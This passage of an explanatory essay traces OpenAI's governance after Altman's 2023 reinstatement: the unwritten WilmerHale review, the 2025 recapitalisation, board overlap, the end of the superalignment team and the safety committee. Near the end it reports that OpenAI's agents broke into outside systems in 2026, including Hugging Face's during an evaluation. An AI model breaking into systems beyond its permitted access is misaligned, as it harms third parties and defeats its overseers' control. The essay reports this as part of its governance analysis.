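| Murati leaves or has a clearly smaller role by the end of 2024 | 75% | She left in September |
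| OpenAI does not release the full report | 85% | It released only the summary |
| Microsoft's observer becomes a voting director | 25% | Microsoft gave up the seat |

This is a good record, though some of the predictions were fairly safe. Mowshowitz said he would have given Altman about the same 85% when the investigation began. Gwern also expected Altman's loyalists to replace the other directors gradually until he had a secure majority. Mowshowitz was less sure that Altman would control the board, but thought it would give him a free hand, which in practice had much the same effect.

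Gwern and Mowshowitz disagreed more about how much danger Altman had been in. Gwern thought that the inquiry had been a serious threat while it lasted and had forced Altman to be cautious. This seems to conflict with the claim that it was too narrow to bring him down, but Altman may not have known how narrow it was. After discussing it with Gwern, Mowshowitz accepted part of the argument but still rated the threat lower. He reasoned that even a "mostly fake" investigation could find something damning, and that if Taylor and Summers had been running a real one, they would have had good reason to hide that from Altman.

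In a joint statement responding to the findings, Toner and McCauley said they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. They wrote that they had told WilmerHale that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable. So the firm had heard the accusation directly from them, but OpenAI's summary contains nothing specific about it. Mowshowitz interpreted the statement as a sign that they considered the investigation inadequate and had little faith in the new directors.

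Taylor and Summers answered the two women in *The Economist* later in 2024. According to Stocktwits' *Larry Summers Resigns From OpenAI Board After Trump Orders Investigation*, they dismissed the concerns and wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Their experience is relevant to whether they could supervise him, but it is weak evidence about how he had treated their predecessors, since a chief executive who has just lost his job over a lack of candor has a strong reason to be open with the next board.

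### No written report

In March 2024, Gwern and Mowshowitz both assumed that a full report existed and that OpenAI would keep it secret. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* that there had never been one. The article drew on interviews with more than 100 people, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

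Farrow explained the finding in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. The directors who had fired Altman demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving. WilmerHale had also investigated Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, and published hundreds of pages on them. Its findings on OpenAI were "kept to oral briefings", and the public got a press release of about 800 words. Farrow said this astonished many legal experts and many people at the company.

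The decision not to produce a written report may have had an ordinary legal motive. OpenAI was facing the securities inquiry and a lawsuit from Musk, and opponents can try to obtain a written report in court. But directors who joined later then had no document to read and depended on what others told them. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". The person is anonymous, and Altman spoke only of what he believed, so it is hard to know which of them is right. Minutes of the briefings, if any exist, would probably settle it.

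Mowshowitz took the article as confirmation. In *OpenAI #16*, he says it shows that Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop the broad investigation they had promised and look only at narrow claims of possible crimes, with a view to acquitting him. He again calls the inquiry "mostly fake". OpenAI never shared a full explanation, which was half of what he had feared in November 2023. It is still unknown whether Taylor and Summers got one themselves, because only the people at the briefings know what WilmerHale told them.

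Shivon Zilis, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, made a similar complaint at the trial in 2026. Field reports that she was troubled by the removal of the directors who had voted against Altman, but found it "more concerning than anything else" that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Zilis has four children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI, so she was not a neutral witness. It was also up to OpenAI, as WilmerHale's client, to decide what to publish. But some of OpenAI's directors were dissatisfied too, and told the New Yorker that continuing doubts about the review could lead to what one of them called "a need for another investigation".

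## What became of the nonprofit's control and the safety work

Besides the review, Taylor and Altman promised on 29 November 2023 to improve OpenAI's governance, and Altman promised to invest further in safety. Mowshowitz could not yet judge either promise, so he noted what they had said and what to watch for.

Altman said most about the structure in his interview with The Verge. Asked whether the nonprofit arrangement would change, he left the answer to the board, but said that "clearly our governance structure had a problem" and that the best fix would take a while. He did not say what the problem was, and people could draw opposite lessons from the crisis. Mowshowitz wanted a board that could dismiss the chief executive and have the dismissal last, while an investor might conclude that a charity's board should not be able to endanger an $86 billion company over a weekend.

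Altman gave staff three priorities: research and "full-stack safety efforts"; products; and the new board's work on governance and the review. Mowshowitz thought this was as good as such a statement can be, but added that nobody can rely on them. Murati told The Verge that OpenAI's approach to safety was not changing and that the dispute had nothing to do with safety. By then she had complained to Sutskever that Altman had misinformed her about a safety review. Mowshowitz asked whether Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, would get "the resources and support they need".

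### The plan to end the charity's control

About a year later, in December 2024, OpenAI announced its first proposal for a new structure. It wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run OpenAI, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

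The charity would therefore have become rich but lost its power over the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, described what would have been left as a separate nonprofit with "no explicit connection to AI safety or security". The board, which was supposed to repair OpenAI's governance and still included Taylor, D'Angelo and Summers, had backed this plan to give up its control of the company.

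The attorneys general of Delaware and California were an obstacle to the plan. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI is a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had started a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. In April 2025, nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent a petition against the plan to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

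On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the plan and announced that the charity would stay in control. Ten days later its lawyers answered the Californian petition with *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accuses the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the organization's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles. But the petitioners were right that the original plan would have cut the charity off from the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, though OpenAI calls the process a constructive dialogue.

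### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Investors now own ordinary shares, with no cap on their profits.

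The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of the size of its stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The California Attorney General (2025) set out the details in a memorandum with OpenAI. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. The Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, but the Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to any material reduction in its rights.

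Jennings and Bonta also obtained conditions on safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organize the campaign against the restructuring, considered the rule for directors and the committee's powers the bright spots.

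On paper, these terms make the nonprofit much more than a rubber stamp, but critics doubted that anyone would use them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board came close to doing so when it dismissed Altman, but its failure gives later directors little reason to try again. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also thought there were many ways the company could end up in charge of the charity.

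### Two boards with mostly the same members

Most obviously, the same people run the Foundation and the company. When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". It had promised the attorneys general that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

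Board membership has changed considerably since the settlement. Summers resigned in November 2025, after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Fidji Simo had already moved from director to OpenAI executive. In July 2026 two bank chief executives joined both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the Foundation's board in September. These changes produced the following membership.

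| Foundation director | Background | Role on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, formerly at Sony | Director |
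| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Non-voting observer |

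Nine of the eleven people who are supposed to supervise the company's directors are themselves company directors. If the company's board refused to dismiss a chief executive who needed to be removed, the Foundation could replace the board, but most of the votes to do so would have to come from people voting themselves out. This overlap is not a new weakness, because a single board governed everything before 2025, but the nine now have two sets of duties. As Foundation directors they owe their loyalty to the mission, while as company directors they may also consider shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. The California Attorney General evidently saw the difficulty, since the memorandum requires them to take annual training on the difference, provided by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

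Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the one-year deadline, and the OpenAI Foundation linked it to the commitments made to the attorneys general. It fits Delaware's version, which calls for two directors who do not serve on the company's board. Under California's slightly different version, "at least one current NFP director", in addition to Kolter, was to serve only on the Foundation's board. This most naturally means that one of the existing directors would leave the company's board, and none of them did. But someone who has never served on that board is probably more independent of it than a former member would be.

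Christiano is also the sort of director Mowshowitz thought the board lacked in March 2024. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns of a "meaningful risk" that people irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, and does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable. He can say so at the company's board meetings, but he cannot vote. He also works for the US government's AI standards center, where he has to stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI.

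### Whether the charity lost value

Taylor (2025) argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalisation gave the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which values the whole company at $500 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI also argues that it needs ordinary shares to raise money and keep its staff, and that a larger company is worth more to every shareholder, including the Foundation.

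Mowshowitz disagreed within days, in a post whose title calls the change potentially the largest theft in human history. He argues that the charity gave up its claim to all profit above the investors' caps in return for about a quarter of the company, and that this moved hundreds of billions of dollars from the charity to investors and employees. He accepts that the charity did far better than it would have under the December 2024 plan, but he thinks the comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because that plan would have taken nearly everything from the charity.

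The disagreement is about how much money OpenAI will make. If it becomes an ordinary successful company, it might never pass the caps, and the charity's old claim would have been worth little. But most of the money would have gone to the charity if OpenAI builds AGI and earns many trillions of dollars, and in that case 26% is a poor exchange. The warrant returns only part of the difference. OpenAI's mission is based on the assumption that AGI is coming, so the company can't comfortably defend a price that makes more sense if AGI never arrives. However, the old claim was worth something only if investors kept funding the research, which they might not have done on the old terms.

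The attorneys general examined the price. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction, and Bonta consented on the condition that it be financially fair or reasonable to the charity. Neither objected. That counts against calling the deal "theft" in the legal sense, but a regulator can accept a deal that is much worse for the charity than one a tougher negotiator would have got.

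The stake has since become more valuable. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reprints part of a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It had started the year with about $14 million. The stake's value has almost certainly risen again in 2026, though new investors may have diluted the Foundation's percentage.

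Most of this wealth exists only on paper. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of its assets, but it had held the shares for only two months. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of Californian nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the organization was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

### What the Musk verdict left open

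Elon Musk's lawsuit could have overturned much of this. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given about $44 million, and he wanted Altman off the board. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late.

OpenAI won on a question of timing, and the jury did not decide whether the company had broken its founding promises, whether Altman had been honest with the old board, or whether the charity got a fair price in 2025. The trial also did not examine whether OpenAI develops AI safely, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that existential risk was outside its scope. The testimony about the firing is useful to historians, but it did not lead to a finding.

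The verdict doesn't bind the attorneys general. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he can take disputes about the memorandum to court in San Francisco. In practice, the two attorneys general are now the main outside check on the Foundation.

### The end of the superalignment team

Mowshowitz's question about Sutskever and Leike was answered within six months. Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned the same day. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team that week and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike was probably the "Jan" on Altman's list of people ready to run the company without him.

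Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had little to gain from inventing a shortage of computing power that his former colleagues could easily have denied.

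When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Reporters later put the team's actual share at 1–2%, which OpenAI disputes. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because OpenAI was buying computing power so quickly that a fifth of what it had in mid-2023, spread over four years, would soon have been a small part of its total. Anyone who read the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's total resources would have expected far more. Leike's complaint does not depend on the percentage, because it was that his team could not get the computing power it needed.

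The settlement failed to keep the two people on whom Mowshowitz thought the safety work depended. Other teams continued, so the departures alone do not prove that OpenAI stopped working on safety. Altman had said he would work with Murati on research and safety, but she left in September 2024.

### What the safety committee can do, and what outsiders can see

Eleven days after Leike's public criticism, OpenAI's board set up its safety and security committee. Altman was initially a member, so he helped oversee his own company's safety decisions. He left in September 2024, and Kolter became chair. D'Angelo and Nakasone are also members, according to Inside Philanthropy, and Christiano joined in 2026.

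The Foundation's control could matter most through the committee, because the committee can act without dismissing anyone. If the board objects to a release, it no longer has to either accept it or start another fight over the chief executive. But Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee quietly gets models fixed or approves everything.

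This became a bigger problem in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so the power to block a release would not have prevented it. But the committee's remit also covers safety practices during development. In September the Ukrainian site InternetUA, drawing on a TechCrunch report, said that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and OpenAI had not answered a question about his views.

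Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. Korbak said he had been the technical contact for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. They accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, and OpenAI replied that they had committed a "breach of trust" (AP, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

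It is hard to take sides without knowing what they shared. At least some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect. The case matters for the board because OpenAI employees who are worried about safety have few legally protected places to turn. California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report a problem inside the company, but generally not those who go to a private organization, according to Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, whom Nolan quotes. The board and its hotline are among the protected options, but they are of little use if employees do not believe that the directors will act.

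California issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI at about the same time. On 16 November it sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, the committee is partly responsible, because reviewing those safeguards was its job. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce records of what the committee knew before the attack and how it responded.
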